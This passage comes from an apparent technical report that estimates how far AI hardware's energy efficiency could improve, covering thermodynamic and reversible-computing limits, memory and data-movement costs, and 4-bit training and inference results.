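Ho and colleagues assumed that hardware would still use transistors and wires, and estimated how far both could improve. Other analysts start from thermodynamics and assume only that the machine erases information as it works. Their ceilings can be tens of thousands of times higher.

### From erasures to operations

Erasing a bit means forcing it to a known value, usually 0, whatever it held before. Two possible states of the device become one, so its entropy falls, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much. Erasure therefore releases at least k_BT ln 2 of heat per bit, which is the Landauer limit. At 300 kelvin, this allows at most 3.48e20 erasures per joule, the figure given in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026). Dividing that figure by the number of bits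 each FLOP erases gives a ceiling in FLOP/J.

The research group Forethought made one such calculation in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note published with limited confidence in its conclusions. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases at least 8 bits. Forethought rounded this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At 3e20 bit erasures per joule, the ceiling is 3e19 FLOP/J, which is 3 million times Forethought's baseline of 1e13 FLOP/J, or about 6.5 OOMs higher.

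The baseline overstated the efficiency of March 2025 hardware. NVIDIA's B200 reaches 4.2e12 FLOP/J at 8 bits, which would have given 6.9 OOMs. Rubin nearly reaches the baseline, at 7.6e12 to 9.7e12 FLOP/J, so the best chips are now about 6.5 OOMs below that ceiling.

### How many bits an operation erases

The count of 10 erasures is much less secure than the Landauer limit. A report on the brain's computing power from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy starts from the same minimum of n erasures for an n-bit operation, but cites a 2011 analysis by Hänninen and colleagues in which the most efficient digital multipliers erase about 8n² bits, or 512 for an 8-bit multiplication, because they also discard intermediate results. Actual chips erase roughly one bit per transistor switch, and another source cited in the report puts an 8-bit digital multiplier at 3,000 transistors. The ceiling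 falls from 3e19 to 6.8e17 FLOP/J with 512 erasures, and to 1.2e17 with 3,000.

Forethought's assumption of 10 bits erased per FLOP can also be too high, because thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing bits but not for arithmetic itself. Open Philanthropy gives the example of splitting a number into its two prime factors. This takes many operations, but multiplying the factors recovers the original number, so in principle the computer need not erase anything. Matrix multiplication, the main workload in AI, could also in principle be done with little erasure. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes 2 billion FLOP, but the inputs and result together hold only 24 million bits at 8 bits per number. A machine that erased nothing along the way and cleared all three matrices at the end would erase 0.012 bits per FLOP, about 800 times fewer than Forethought assumed.

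Counting only the output gives far larger gaps. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that AI hardware uses 1e19 to 1e20 times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Its figure for energy use is about 1.8 joules per generated token. Dividing this by the minimum energy needed to erase 16 bits, enough to pick one token out of 65,536, gives 4e19. That is within the paper's range, so the paper appears to treat the billions of operations behind each token as needing no energy in principle.

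### The reliability margin

With an energy barrier of k_BT ln 2, the probability of a thermal error, e^(−E/k_BT), is one half, so the device stores no information. Ho and colleagues allowed 10 to 100 times this energy for reliable switching, which lowers the error probability to about one in 1,000 at 10 times and one in 10^30 at 100 times.

A large chip needs to be near the top of that range. Suppose it performs 10^16 operations per second, each requiring 300 switching events. If one event in 10^17 fails, the chip makes about 30 errors per second. Reducing this to one error per year requires a barrier of 60 k_BT, which is 87 times the Landauer limit. Neural networks tolerate some wrong bits in their arithmetic, so part of the chip could use a lower barrier, but this would save little energy because each factor of ten in reliability changes the barrier by only 2.3 k_BT.

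The table combines this margin with the different erasure counts. It assumes that each erasure turns the whole barrier energy into heat, as in conventional circuits, and it excludes wires.

| Erasures per 8-bit operation | Heat per erasure | Ceiling (8-bit FLOP/J) | OOMs above 1e13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | k_BT ln 2 | 3.5e19 | 6.5 |
| 512 | k_BT ln 2 | 6.8e17 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 60 k_BT | 4.0e17 | 4.6 |
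| 512 | 60 k_BT | 7.9e15 | 2.9 |
| 3,000 | 60 k_BT | 1.3e15 | 2.1 |

Together, a realistic multiplier and reliable switching remove 3.6 to 4.4 of the 6.5 orders of magnitude. The figure in the last row is very close to the central CMOS estimate of 1.2e15 at 8 bits. The match is partly a coincidence, because the CMOS figure includes wires and assumes fewer switches.

The most favourable transistor-only value in the CMOS model lies between these extremes. Ho and colleagues combined the fewest switches (30 per 4-bit operation) with the least heat per switch (3e-20 joules) to get 1.1e18 FP4/J. This is about 5 OOMs above Forethought's baseline and 4.8 above Rubin's 4-bit efficiency. At 8 bits, the square rule reduces it to 2.8e17, about a hundredth of Forethought's ceiling. Heat per switch and the number of switches each contribute roughly a factor of ten to that gap. Even this value is hard to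 treat as a realistic target, because its switches would be too unreliable and its wires would have to use no energy. The central estimate, which includes wires, is more than 200 times lower.

### Physical law and engineering

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a blog post responding to the writer Jacob Cannell, argues that a thermodynamic ceiling should not include the reliability margin. A high energy barrier protects a bit, but physics does not require a machine to turn the barrier's energy into heat when it erases the bit. The machine could recover most of that energy and lose only k_BT ln 2. The post makes the same point about wires, since moving a bit has no minimum energy loss. Cannell replied that every conventional computer does lose the whole signal energy, in both its switches and its wires, and that he had meant the limits of conventional machines.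 He accepted that he should always have added that qualifier.

The two positions are compatible. Thermodynamics alone does not rule out 3e19 FLOP/J, but nobody has a design that comes close. The machine would have to hold its signals far above thermal noise and still recover nearly all of their energy, move data almost without loss, and multiply without discarding intermediate results. Forethought presents 3e19 FLOP/J as a limit for non-reversible computing, but such a machine would need most of the technology of a reversible one.

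For the same reason, the figure is a poor forecast. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits of this kind "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". According to Open Philanthropy, digital computers use 1e5 to 1e6 times the Landauer limit per erased bit, and progress should level off at 1e3 to 1e5 times. At 512 erasures per operation, the better end of that forecast, 1e3 times the limit, is 6.8e14 FLOP/J, slightly more than half the central CMOS ceiling.

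### How reversible computing avoids the limit

The Landauer limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that never erases information has no known minimum energy per operation. Such a computer needs circuits that return the energy of each signal to the power supply, and reversible logic, in which the outputs always determine the inputs.

Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, a description of a tool that converts ordinary circuit designs into energy-recovering ones, explains the electrical side. A conventional gate loses ½CV² in charging because it connects an empty capacitor directly to the full supply voltage. An adiabatic circuit raises the supply voltage gradually over a time t. The voltage across the transistor then stays small, and for ramps much longer than RC the loss is

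E = (RC/t) × C × V²

where R is the resistance of the charging path. When the voltage ramps down again, the charge flows back into the supply. With a capacitance of 1 femtofarad and a resistance of 10,000 ohms, RC is 10 picoseconds, so a ramp of one nanosecond loses 1% of CV², a fiftieth of the conventional loss. A slower ramp loses less, until leakage during the longer wait cancels the gain.

Reversible logic matters well before the minimum heat of erasing a bit, k_BT ln 2, becomes significant. Thornton points out that a gate that erases a bit has no path for returning the charge, so it loses the full switching energy, which in CMOS is about six orders of magnitude more than that minimum.

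### What reversibility costs

The most obvious drawback of reversible chips is that they must run slowly to save energy. The energy lost per operation falls in proportion to speed, so ten chips running at a tenth of the speed can ideally do the same work for a tenth of the energy. Quanta Magazine (2025) presents AI as a promising application because its computations already run in parallel. But Ho and colleagues put an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000, so nine more chips would cost $270,000 and save $2,700. Reversible chips would have to be far cheaper to make, or electricity far scarcer, for the energy savings to cover the price of the extra chips.

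Thornton notes that most adiabatic designs also carry each signal on a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. They need several power supplies whose voltages rise and fall slowly in a fixed sequence, and the savings disappear if these supplies are inefficient. An adiabatic circuit also charges every node in every cycle, even if the value there has not changed. In a conventional circuit perhaps a tenth of the nodes switch in each cycle, so adiabatic operation has to cut the energy used per node by more than a factor of ten before it saves anything.

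Avoiding erasure also takes extra computation. A reversible computer clears an intermediate result by reversing the steps that produced it, so it must keep or recompute the inputs to those steps. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) gives the lowest-energy schedule for a long chain of steps with limited memory. With room for S saved states, a computer can run at most 2^(S−1) steps without erasure. Each additional saved state doubles that limit but nearly triples the number of operations.

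They proved that the best schedule for a long computation is usually to run a block of steps reversibly, erase one saved state and repeat. Suppose an erasure counts as eight units, a reversible step counts as one, and there is room for four saved states. The best block then advances the computation by four steps using nine reversible operations and one erasure, for a total of 17 units, or 4.25 per step. Erasing after every step would take 9 units per step, so an eightfold difference between the two operations yields only about a twofold saving. If an erasure counts for no more than a reversible step, reversibility saves nothing.

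Frank and Edwards modelled the possible gains from adiabatic logic in future CMOS processes. In their preliminary results, it does up to about 100 times as much switching per joule as the best conventional logic, including logic at very low voltage, and about 400 times as much if the conventional circuit has to run at the same voltage as the adiabatic one. These gains would exceed anything they expect from conventional CMOS. But the estimates apply to dies that each draw around 0.01 watts, whereas an H100 draws 700 watts, and they do not yet include the extra circuitry or steps that adiabatic logic needs.

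### Measured results

The best measured result for a reversible system in ordinary CMOS seems to come from Ice River, a test chip that the start-up Vaire Computing made in a 22-nanometre process. *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* (Quantum Zeitgeist) reports energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 MHz. The adder's factor is a gain of 0.15 orders of magnitude. It matches the saving of about 30% over a regular chip that *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* (Science News) reports from an August 2025 test. Hannah Earley of Vaire told eeNews Europe that the team had kept the logic simple and unoptimised, so the result mainly demonstrates the energy-recovery circuit (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*).

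Superconducting devices get much closer to the limit. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports a memory bit that flips at an estimated five times the minimum energy, at −269°C (4 kelvin). Cooling does not reduce the minimum energy for the system as a whole. Erasing a bit releases 75 times less heat at 4 kelvin than at 300 kelvin, but even an ideal refrigerator needs enough work to bring the total back to k_BT ln 2 at room temperature.

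Real refrigerators need far more. Johnson (2026), in slides on superconducting electronics, lists 4e-19 joules for a 4-bit multiplication in adiabatic superconducting logic and 4e-14 joules in 5-nanometre CMOS. Cooling reduces this advantage from about 100,000 times to about 100 times. This implies around 4e-16 joules per multiplication with cooling included, or 2.5e15 multiplications per joule, which is about half the central CMOS ceiling at 4 bits.

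## How memory and data movement lower the ceiling

The ceiling of 4.7e15 FP4/J leaves out the energy needed to fetch numbers from memory. With that included, the energy of an operation is

E_FLOP = E_arithmetic + (bits moved per FLOP) × (energy per bit)

*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), which models the electricity use of language models, splits the energy of each request in the same way. Energy per bit depends on the hardware, while bits moved per FLOP depends on how often the chip reuses each number. A chip that fetches a 4-bit number for a single operation moves 4 bits per FLOP, but only 0.004 if it uses that number for a thousand operations. Arithmetic intensity is the inverse measure, the number of operations per unit of data fetched.

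### What it costs to move a bit

Chips use two main kinds of memory. SRAM consists of ordinary transistors on the chip itself. DRAM stores each bit as charge on a capacitor and packs far more data into the same area. HBM is a form of DRAM.

| Path | Energy (pJ/bit) | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Small SRAM on the chip | 0.05 | Manufacturer's |
| Large cache on the chip | 0.5–2.8 | Design study |
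| Wire across the chip | 0.6 | Published estimate |
| DRAM stacked on the chip | 0.66–0.88 | Published estimate |
| HBM3E | 3.4–6.9 | Reported to measured |
| HBM4 | 3.1–6.7 | Rough to modelled |
| Link to another chip | 1–10 | Published estimate |
| Memory on the circuit board | about 12 | Manufacturer's |

The SRAM figure comes from a talk by the start-up d-Matrix, covered in ServeTheHome's *d-Matrix Raptor 3D-DRAM Accelerator for Generative Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). *LLMET* (2026), a framework for studying new on-chip memories, gives the cache values. Ho and colleagues list the values for cross-chip wires and links. The stacked-DRAM range is from *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026). The circuit-board figure is from slides that AMD's Ralph Wittig showed at Stanford (2026).

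The best evidence on HBM3E's energy use is a direct measurement. Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, ran a read-heavy test program on three NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The memory drew an average of 248 watts while delivering 4.52 terabytes per second, or 6.9 pJ per bit. *LLMET* uses 5.74 pJ per bit, and Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026), in *RPU*, cite a reported value of 3.44. These figures may not all cover the same components. Power also depends on the data values; in older HBM2 chips, Olgun and colleagues found that constantly changing bits on one set of internal wires raised power by 29%.

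Nobody seems to have published an independent measurement of HBM4's energy use. Olgun and colleagues project 6.2 to 6.7 pJ per bit at the higher of its supply voltages. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives a rough figure of 40 watts for a stack that delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second, or 3.1 pJ per bit. NVIDIA's specifications for a 40,000-GPU site imply that each Rubin chip has 20 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. At 6.7 pJ per bit, Rubin's memory would draw about 1,070 watts, around half of the chip's unofficial power rating. HBM3E took 35% of the H200's power budget. If HBM4 took the same share of Rubin's, it would use 3.9 to 5.0 pJ per bit.

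Links between chips also use noticeable power. insideHPC's *NVIDIA Releases Details on Next-Gen Vera Rubin AI Platform* (2026) lists a link bandwidth of 3.6 terabytes per second for each Rubin GPU. At 1 to 10 pJ per bit, running those links at full rate would take between 29 and 290 watts.

### Reading a model's weights

A language model generates text one token at a time. For each token, the chip multiplies each weight (a learned parameter) by another number and adds the product to a sum, so each token takes 2 FLOP per weight.

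At about 4 pJ per bit, reading a 4-bit weight from HBM takes 16 pJ. With a single user, each weight read is used for only 2 FLOP, so memory adds 8 pJ per FLOP, compared with about 0.2 femtojoules per FLOP for arithmetic at the CMOS ceiling. Servers therefore batch tokens from many users and apply each weight they fetch to the whole batch. Memory energy per FLOP would match arithmetic energy at the ceiling only if each weight were used for about 75,000 FLOP, which takes a batch of about 38,000 tokens. Even then, the chip would reach only half the ceiling, because memory would use as much energy as arithmetic.

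| Energy per bit | Per 4-bit weight | Per FLOP at batch 1 | Batch at which memory matches the arithmetic ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 pJ (HBM4, rough) | 12 pJ | 6.2 pJ | 29,000 |
| 4 pJ (round figure) | 16 pJ | 8 pJ | 38,000 |
| 6.9 pJ (HBM3E, measured) | 28 pJ | 13.8 pJ | 65,000 |

Present chips can use much smaller batches because their arithmetic is less efficient. Rubin uses 51 to 66 femtojoules per FP4 operation at its rated power, and memory access at 6.9 pJ per bit uses the same energy per operation at a batch size of about 210 to 270. Each improvement in arithmetic efficiency raises the necessary batch size in proportion. Small batches already use much more energy per operation. Adiletta and colleagues measured an H100 using about 1 pJ per 16-bit operation on work with high data reuse, and 10 to 1,000 times as much at low batch sizes.

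Large batches also slow the response to each user and need more memory. *TokenJoule* (2026) estimates the energy efficiency of running a 235-billion-parameter model on GPUs with different types of memory. Above 20 tokens per second per user, batches stay small, and HBM yields 12% to 15% more tokens per joule than GDDR7, a graphics memory mounted on the circuit board. At lower speeds, GDDR7's greater capacity allows larger batches. It then yields up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule as HBM, although it uses 1.4 times as much energy per bit.

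Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks (experts), need even larger batches. If each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, the average expert processes 1/32 of the batch. At 6.9 pJ per bit, matching the arithmetic ceiling would then require a batch of about 2 million tokens.

### Why users cannot share the stored context

Batching does little for attention, the step in which the model relates the current token to all earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the server stores two sets of numbers for every earlier token, called keys and values, in a key-value (KV) cache. All users share the same weights, but the server has to read a separate cache for each conversation, except where several prompts begin with identical text.

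Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the size of the cache as

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

where a head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel. For LLaMA-3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, they calculate 43 gigabytes for a context of 128,000 tokens at 16 bits, against 140 gigabytes for the weights.

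In that model, eight query heads share each set of keys and values, so each cached number is used in 16 FLOP per generated token, regardless of batch size. With 4-bit numbers and 6.9 pJ per bit, reading the cache takes 1.7 pJ per FLOP, about 8,000 times the energy per FLOP at the arithmetic ceiling.

Suppose a server stores both weights and cache in 4 bits and runs a batch of 1,000 users, each with a 128,000-token context. Generating one token then takes about 590 millijoules to read the user's cache, 2 millijoules for the user's share of the weights, and 25 to 32 millijoules for arithmetic at Rubin's peak efficiency. Eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would save only 4% to 5% of the total. With a context of 4,000 tokens, it would save about 30%.

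Model designers can relax this limit. Patel and Singh describe multi-head latent attention, which compresses keys and values together and makes the cache roughly ten times smaller than storing a separate set for every head. Generating several tokens per pass also helps, because the model then reads the cache once for all of them.

### Reuse during training

Training processes every position of a text at once, so the chip can fetch a key once and use it for many later tokens. Batches contain millions of tokens, which spreads the work of fetching the weights over many tokens. But the chip also has to fetch activations, the numbers that the weights multiply, and the size of its on-chip memory limits how many times it can use each weight or activation per fetch.

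A chip calculating a square block of b × b results takes in b weights and b activations at each step and performs b² multiplications and b² additions, so it performs b FLOP for each number it fetches. The running sums have to stay on the chip, and at 16 bits each, a block of 7,000 × 7,000 sums fills 98 megabytes. Reading a 4-bit number from HBM takes 27.6 pJ at the measured rate. With b at 7,000, that is 3.9 femtojoules per FLOP, or 19 times the energy per FLOP at the arithmetic ceiling. To match that ceiling, b would have to be about 130,000, and the sums would fill 34 gigabytes.

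The same calculation applies to on-chip memory. If an array of 256 × 256 multipliers reads 4-bit inputs from SRAM at 0.05 pJ per bit, each input serves 256 FLOP and the reads add 0.8 femtojoules per FLOP. Together, arithmetic and SRAM reads then use 1.0 femtojoule per FLOP, which lowers the ceiling from 4.7e15 to about 1.0e15 FLOP/J before counting any reads from HBM.

### Slower growth in bandwidth

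Energy per bit also limits bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, because higher bandwidth takes more power. d-Matrix calculates that moving 100 terabytes per second through HBM at 2.4 pJ per bit would take 1.92 kilowatts.

Bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed for decades. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) reports that peak FLOP/s rose 60,000-fold over 20 years, while DRAM bandwidth rose 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips rose 30-fold. For AI accelerators up to 2023, Epoch AI found that FLOP/s doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. In Google's chips, FLOP/s at a fixed 16-bit precision rose 50-fold from TPU v2 to v7, while HBM bandwidth rose 12-fold, according to slides by the computer architect John Hennessy of Stanford. ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the memory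 maker Micron still sees accelerator FLOP/s tripling every two years while HBM bandwidth less than doubles.

NVIDIA's latest chips fit this trend less well. From the H100 to Rubin, bandwidth rose sixfold, from 3.3 to 20 terabytes per second, while dense 16-bit FLOP/s rose only fourfold. The gap between compute and bandwidth widened only in narrow number formats. An H100 can perform about 600 8-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one 8-bit number, while Rubin can perform about 875 FP4 operations in the time it takes to fetch one 4-bit number. NVIDIA got much of the extra bandwidth by adding memory stacks and widening the connection to each one. Ma and Patterson list eight HBM stacks on Rubin and five on the H100, with twice as many data pins per stack on Rubin.

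### How far energy per bit could fall

Adiletta and colleagues attribute 74% of the energy used in HBM to moving data within the stack, 14% to the interface with the processor, and 12% to opening rows of memory cells. Improving the interface alone therefore saves little. SemiAnalysis reports that Samsung reduced the interface voltage from 1.1 volts in HBM3E to 0.75 in HBM4. By the CV² rule, this saves 54% of the interface energy but only about 7% of the total. The manufacturers report larger gains, which must come partly from other changes. Micron advertises 20% better efficiency for HBM4 than for HBM3E, and Samsung claims 40% in its announcement on Design & Reuse.

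Shorter paths inside the memory save more. Adiletta and colleagues modelled small HBM stacks with less capacity and shorter internal wires. One design needed 1.45 pJ per bit, a factor of 2.4 below their figure for HBM3E, but would cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte. Ma and Patterson estimate that placing the arithmetic in the bottom die of an HBM stack would reduce power by a factor of two to three. *System-Technology Co-Optimization of Bitline Routing and Bonding Pathways in Monolithic 3D DRAM* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which a DRAM with many layers of cells on one die used 60% less energy to read and write.

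Stacking DRAM directly on the processor could cut energy per bit to between 0.66 and 0.88 pJ, roughly a tenth of the measured HBM3E value. A d-Matrix test chip reached 0.35 pJ, apparently for the connection alone. Heat is the main difficulty, because hot DRAM loses its charge faster. According to ServeTheHome, d-Matrix limits its stack to 0.5 watts per square millimetre, while an H100, including its memory, draws about 0.86 watts per square millimetre of processor die. A shorter connection may also save little energy overall. *Upright DRAM on Logic* (2026) models a design that lowers link energy from 1.3 to 1.0 pJ per bit but memory energy per token only from 44.7 to 43.9 millijoules. In the same study, stacking ordinary HBM on the processor more than doubled energy per token.

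The remaining option is to keep the weights in on-chip SRAM, where access takes about 0.05 pJ per bit if the memory is small and close to the arithmetic. An SRAM cell is about ten times as large as a DRAM cell, which limits capacity. A pair of d-Matrix's earlier cards holds only about 4 gigabytes. SRAM also leaks tens of watts at gigabyte scale, so leakage matters here, although Ho and colleagues could ignore it in their arithmetic model. Cerebras and Groq both built chips that relied on SRAM alone, but Ma and Patterson note that both later had to add external DRAM.

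### Ceilings that include memory

The table uses these figures to estimate the headroom over present hardware. The estimates assume 4-bit numbers, arithmetic at the CMOS ceiling and the SRAM reads described above. The baseline is a chip with Rubin's arithmetic efficiency and memory at 6.9 pJ per bit. Rubin's power rating already includes some memory power, so the baseline slightly overstates present energy use.

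| Workload | HBM stays at 6.9 pJ/bit | Stacked DRAM at 0.7 pJ/bit | All data in SRAM at 0.05 pJ/bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, blocks of 7,000 × 7,000 | 11–14 | 39–50 | 54–68 |
| Generation, weights only, batch of 1,000 | 4–5 | 27–33 | 59–73 |
| Generation, weights only, batch of 1 | 1.0 | 10 | 140 |
| Generation, reading the KV cache | 1.0 | 10 | 130 |

Counting arithmetic alone, the headroom over Rubin was a factor of 240 to 310. With present HBM, about a twentieth of that remains for training and almost none for generation with long contexts. Stacked DRAM raises the headroom to about 40 for training and 10 for long-context generation. The SRAM column is mostly hypothetical for large models, because their data would not fit. If HBM uses 3 pJ per bit instead of 6.9, the first column's values for training and for the batch of 1,000 nearly double, and its other two values hardly change.

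These limits come from existing or proposed memories, whereas the arithmetic ceiling assumes devices that nobody has built. With the same optimistic wires and voltage, sending a bit 5 millimetres would take about 0.02 pJ, and Ho and colleagues put the energy to store a bit in DRAM at 0.01 pJ. At a total of 0.03 pJ per bit, memory would be 230 times as efficient as measured HBM3E, so it might have as much theoretical headroom as arithmetic. But memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. By *LLMET*'s figures, energy per bit fell by only 13% between HBM2E (2019) and HBM3E (2023). At that rate a tenfold improvement would take more than 60 years, so any large gain will probably have to come from moving memory closer to the arithmetic units.

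## Lower precision, specialised circuits and sparsity

Better transistors account for only a small part of the past improvement in AI chips. In his 2023 talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, NVIDIA's chief scientist Bill Dally estimated where the rest came from. NVIDIA's best chip of 2012 performed 3.94 trillion operations per second, and the H100 performs 4,000 trillion, about 1,000 times as many. Dally extended the comparison to the B200 in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024).

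| Source of the gain | 2012 to H100 | 2012 to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number representation | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Larger chip | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

Energy efficiency improved less, by a factor of 1,250 up to the B200, because power per chip roughly quadrupled. The comparison also changes units. It starts with 32-bit operations, ends with 4-bit ones, and counts skipped multiplications as if the chip had performed them. Dally's chart labels its axis as 8-bit integer operations, but by that measure Rubin would be slower than the H100. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026) lists Rubin's dense 8-bit integer rate as 250 trillion operations per second, about an eighth of the H100's. The rate is lower because NVIDIA now favours 8-bit floating-point numbers.

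Process improvements depend on transistor scaling, which the next section covers. The other efficiency gains come from design choices, some of which have little room left for improvement.

### Instruction overhead

Before a processor can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers it refers to. Dally puts this overhead at 30 picojoules per instruction in an old 45-nanometre process. A single 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead uses 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

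A matrix instruction spreads the same overhead over many operations by multiplying two small blocks of numbers at once. Two 4 × 4 blocks, for example, require 64 multiplications. NVIDIA's 16-bit matrix instruction uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic, as much as 73 separate multiply-adds. With overhead included, the energy per multiply-add falls from 31.5 to 1.9 picojoules, a 16-fold saving.

Dally gives the remaining overhead as 22% for this instruction and 16% for an 8-bit version whose arithmetic uses 160 picojoules. These percentages appear to be shares of the total energy. Relative to the arithmetic alone, which is how the 2,000% was measured, they are 27% and 19%. Removing all the remaining overhead would improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.3. This gain would not add to the headroom calculated earlier, because the CMOS ceiling already assumes very little overhead.

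### Why shorter numbers save energy

Dally's 45-nanometre figures fit the earlier rule that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the bit width. An 8-bit integer multiplication takes 0.2 picojoules and a 32-bit one takes 3.1, about 16 times as much for four times the width. The energy of additions and memory traffic grows roughly in proportion to width. For example, an 8-bit addition takes 0.03 picojoules and a 32-bit one takes 0.1.

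As numbers get shorter, multiplication accounts for a smaller part of the total energy, and shortening them further saves less. Suppose a chip adds every product to a 32-bit running sum, at 0.1 picojoules per addition. A 4-bit multiplication takes 0.05 picojoules under the square rule, and a 2-bit one takes 0.0125.

| Bit width of the inputs | Multiplication (pJ) | Addition (pJ) | Total (pJ) | Gain over previous row |
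|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | – |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.1 | 0.1125 | 1.3 |

The real gain from moving from 4 to 2 bits could be larger, because designers can use narrower sums for part of the work, but the square rule limits it to a factor of four. Commercial chips have so far gained less than the rule allows. The rule predicts that FP4 will run 16 times as fast as FP16, but it runs four times as fast on the B200 and 8.75 times as fast on Rubin.

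### Training in 4 bits

A 4-bit floating-point number in the usual format can only be 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. To cover a useful range, chips store a shared scale factor for each small block of numbers. NVFP4, NVIDIA's format, uses one 8-bit factor for every 16 numbers, which brings the storage to 4.5 bits per number. The largest number in the block determines the scale, so one unusually large number can erase the detail in the others. If the largest number is 12, for example, the scale is 2, the smallest nonzero magnitude is 1, and a value of 0.4 rounds to zero.

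NVIDIA tested the format in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and comparing it with an FP8 version. The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. On coding tasks, the 4-bit model scored 56.7% and the FP8 model 59.5%.

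NVIDIA has since used the method for a much larger model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens. To estimate how much 4-bit training reduces accuracy, NVIDIA copied the model at three points in training, switched each copy to 16 bits and continued for 74 billion tokens. On average, the loss was less than 0.4% higher with 4-bit training than with 16-bit. The full difference may be larger, because two of the three gaps were still widening slightly when the test ended, and a training instability affected both precisions in the third comparison.

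Even a small difference in loss can take considerable compute to make up. In an early scaling law from OpenAI, loss falls with roughly the 0.05 power of compute, so closing a gap of 0.4% takes about 8% more compute and a gap of 1.5% about 35% more. Later scaling laws include a floor below which loss cannot fall, so each percentage point takes more compute to close for large models. Under the early law, the speedup from 4-bit training still outweighs the extra compute, since NVIDIA's chips run FP4 two to three times as fast as FP8.

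None of these models was trained entirely in 4 bits. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best features of several methods and reduced the gap with 16-bit training to about 0.8% for a 30-billion-parameter model and 1.2% for an 8-billion-parameter one. When they put every linear layer of the smaller model in 4 bits, training broke down after 300 billion tokens, but it remained stable with the last 15% of the network in 16 bits. They also found that the ranking of methods kept changing until well after 150 billion tokens, so short experiments can make a poor method look good.

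The layers left in 16 bits limit the overall speedup. If they account for 15% of the arithmetic and Rubin runs the rest 8.75 times as fast, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.15 + 0.85/8.75), or about 4. Even infinitely fast 4-bit arithmetic could not raise it above 6.7. NVIDIA suggests that 8 bits may be enough for these sensitive layers, which would bring Rubin's speedup to 7.6. These figures cover only the linear layers, and models also keep most of their attention calculations in higher precision.

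### Running models in 4 bits

Finished models tolerate 4-bit numbers better than models in training, particularly if only the weights are in 4 bits. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) compares three published models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking store the weights of their expert subnetworks in 4 bits but keep layers such as attention in higher precision. In DeepSeek's 4-bit release, most of the parameters not stored in 4 bits are in FP8.

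Compressing the weights reduces memory traffic but does not by itself make the arithmetic more efficient. During the additional training that prepares *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) for FP4, for example, the system rounds the expert weights to 4 bits and then converts them to FP8 for the calculations. To make the arithmetic more efficient, the activations have to be in 4 bits too, and the chip has to round them while the model runs.

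*VR-SparseQuant* (Khaki, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of each step on Rubin. The table gives the accuracy of two models, Qwen3.5-4B and the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Nano, on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition with simple rounding.

| Weights | Activations | Qwen3.5-4B | Nemotron-3-Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| 4-bit | 16-bit | 71.1% | 86.7% |
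| 4-bit | 4-bit | 58.9% | 78.9% |
| 4-bit | 4-bit, VR-SparseQuant | 67.8% | 86.7% |

The smaller model loses far more. Better rounding recovers much of the loss. Qwen3.5-4B scores 80.0% with both weights and activations in 4 bits when quantised with AWQ, an established method. The competition has only 30 questions and the scores average three runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

A larger set of tests shows smaller losses. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares the 16-bit and 4-bit (NVFP4) versions of NVIDIA's Super model. Both solve 52.2% of the programming problems in SWE-Bench Verified. The 4-bit version scores 1.1 points lower on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 2.4 points lower on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. It scores 1.9 points higher on the professional tasks of GDPval.

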